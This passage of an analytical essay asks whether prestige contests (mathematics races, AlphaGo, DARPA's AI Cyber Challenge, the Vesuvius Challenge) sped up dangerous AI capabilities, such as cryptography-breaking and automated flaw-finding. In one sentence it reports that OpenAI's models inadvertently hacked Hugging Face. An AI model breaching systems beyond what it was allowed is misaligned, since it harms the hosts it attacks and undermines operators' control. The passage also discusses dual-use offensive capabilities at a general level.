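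Developers were already finding such flaws. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. In *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, Faisal (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, a standard that protects websites and online banking.

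On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, in a joint statement with two other bodies, it said there was no immediate and widespread threat (both are described in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026)). The two assessments may be compatible, since a weakness can be serious without being usable yet.

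According to the New York Times, the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. VandeHei (2026) also reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration asked for a pause, partly because officials feared that China might steal the work, and that it is unclear whether every company agreed. The agency has disputed these accounts, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026). The companies' statement announced no pause, but OpenAI's chief research officer had already told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*.

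Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, opposes slowing the research. She supports careful disclosure, so that defenders have time to act (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). But she argues that people trust an encryption system because it has survived determined attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers without such an interest agree with her. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who wrote in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world is choosing new standards anyway.

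The disagreement depends on whether early discoveries help defenders more than attackers. Suppose replacing the old encryption takes three years and attackers will be able to break it in four. Defenders who start now finish a year early. If a contest lets attackers break it 18 months sooner, the old systems are exposed for six months. But if the contest also frightens defenders into finishing in 18 months, they again have a year to spare. OpenAI and Anthropic have moved their own replacement forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, so the warning has worked on them. Hospitals and small governments may take much longer. New encryption also can't protect messages that spies have already recorded and stored to read later.

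Goldwasser defends research that deliberately tests cryptography and reports what it finds. A company that trains a model to win at mathematics may find the same weaknesses without having planned whom to tell.

### Did the wish to win cause it?

Developers would have had strong reasons to build models that reason well even if nobody admired mathematics. Customers pay for models that write software and carry out long tasks. Mathematics is also convenient for training because a computer can check answers without a person. The day OpenAI heard the Navier–Stokes rumors, it said it would soon release GPT-6 Astra widely, although the model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company planned to limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first.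 OpenAI had therefore built a product with dangerous skills before its agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

The Navier–Stokes race in September 2026 also can't have caused the cryptography findings that Anthropic described in July, more than a month earlier. The company's researchers had used a model called Claude Mythos Preview to find one weakness in a proposed standard for digital signatures and another in a simplified version of a common cipher. Neither put any system in use at risk. The Olympiad and FrontierMath are harder to rule out as causes, since developers had been competing on them for a year or more by then.

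OpenAI also had its powerful internal model before it heard the rumors. The race determined how the company used the model for a few days but did not produce it, just as the Moon race did not produce the long-range missile.

Prestige still had some effect. No ordinary customer would have paid millions of dollars for a proof about fluids, so OpenAI must have valued the honor, the publicity or the test of its model. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and a famous result may impress investors as well as mathematicians. Mathematical contests probably sped up the development of dangerous abilities somewhat by giving training teams a clear target and helping companies recruit mathematicians, but commercial demand would have produced most of these abilities fairly soon. Internal budgets could help test this, because the contests mattered more if developers spent much more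 on mathematics than their products needed.

### AlphaGo and China's AI plans

An admired contest can also speed up a race through its effect on the people who watch it. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one. AlphaGo could only play Go, though DeepMind later applied its training methods to other games. The investor Kai-Fu Lee wrote in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that more than 280 million people in China had watched, and called the match China's "Sputnik moment."

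There is some evidence that an admired contest can speed up dangerous AI capabilities. In July 2017 China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Two professors who had advised on it told the New York Times that AlphaGo's victory had much the same effect as Sputnik. Elsa Kania, who studies the Chinese military, found that year that the match had caught the attention of senior officers and led to seminars on what AI could do in war.

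But the Chinese government had named AI as a priority in a national internet plan in July 2015, eight months before the match. It published a three-year AI program in May 2016, which officials had probably begun drafting before Lee Sedol lost. The White House released its own AI research strategy that October, which could also have influenced Beijing. Statements by advisers show what people remembered as important, and a dramatic match is easier to remember than committee work. AlphaGo probably helped officials win money and attention for plans they already had.

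South Korea reacted faster. Two days after the match ended, its government announced about 1 trillion won, then over $800 million, for AI research over five years. When AlphaGo played the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, Chinese authorities stopped live broadcasts of the match in China, which suggests they cared how a defeat would look. Governments treated DeepMind's exhibition of skill partly as a measure of national standing.

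### Paying people to find software flaws

The military agency DARPA deliberately promoted a dangerous skill through the AI Cyber Challenge. It announced the contest in 2023 and offered $29.5 million in prizes over two years for systems that could find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA planted flaws in widely used open-source programs for the competitors' systems to search for.

In the final round, in August 2025, the seven finalists' systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Each task cost about $152 on average. Team Atlanta, a group from universities and Samsung, won the $4 million first prize.

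Supporters argue that attackers will search for flaws anyway, so software owners need to find them first. The rules supported this aim by awarding more points for a working repair than for finding a flaw. The finalists also agreed to release their systems publicly so that volunteers who maintain free software could use them. The wider industry still makes this argument. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an August 2026 letter whose signatories predicted that AI attacks would become more numerous and complicated, but argued that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses.

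An attacker can also use the public systems, and needs only the part that finds flaws. A repair protects nobody until users install it, and DARPA's score counted repaired code without counting whether users had installed the repairs. The letter followed several breaches involving advanced models, including one in July in which OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

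Even so, the challenge probably added little to the danger. The teams mostly built software around models that companies were already selling, and Google had announced in 2024 that its AI had found a real flaw in a widely used database program. Flaw-finding was therefore going to be automated with or without DARPA. The contest gave people a reason to work on repairs, which are harder to sell than dramatic discoveries.

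### Judging a contest before it starts

Four questions can help a sponsor decide whether an AI contest is safe to hold. The table applies them to the race between developers to solve famous mathematical problems and to the Vesuvius Challenge, which in 2023 offered $700,000 to anyone who could read part of a Roman scroll that the eruption of Vesuvius had turned to charcoal.

| Question | Vesuvius Challenge | Race for famous mathematical problems |
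|---|---|---|
| Does the skill transfer to something dangerous? | Hardly; it is the ability to detect ink in X-ray scans | Yes; the same reasoning can find weaknesses in encryption |
| Who holds the results? | Everyone; winners had to publish their methods | The public gets the proofs, but the developer keeps the model |
| Does winning need a larger general model? | No; small specialized models were enough | It helps a great deal |
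| Would the work happen anyway? | Probably much more slowly | Mostly, because customers want models that reason well |

The Vesuvius Challenge is an admired contest that did not speed up dangerous AI capabilities. Three students won the main prize by recovering more than 2,000 Greek letters, which did not require a more powerful general model. However, the contest would not have slowed a dangerous race, because frontier developers had no reason to compete in it.

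The mathematical race fails the first three questions, but the fourth limits how much of the danger can be attributed to it. If commercial demand would have produced the same model a few months later, the race only brought the danger forward by those months. That could still matter if defenders needed the time to replace their encryption.

Who should receive a contest's results depends on how they could be used. Others can check and reuse published code that reads a scroll, but a published way to break encryption would help thieves. A sponsor whose contest might produce dangerous findings should decide beforehand who will receive them and how long defenders will have them before anyone else does.

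Better rules could make some mathematical contests safer. A sponsor could limit computing power, as ARC Prize does in its cash competition, or reward explanations that people can understand. But developers can compete without a sponsor. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium prizes, could not have slowed OpenAI by changing the prize rules, because OpenAI did not want the money.
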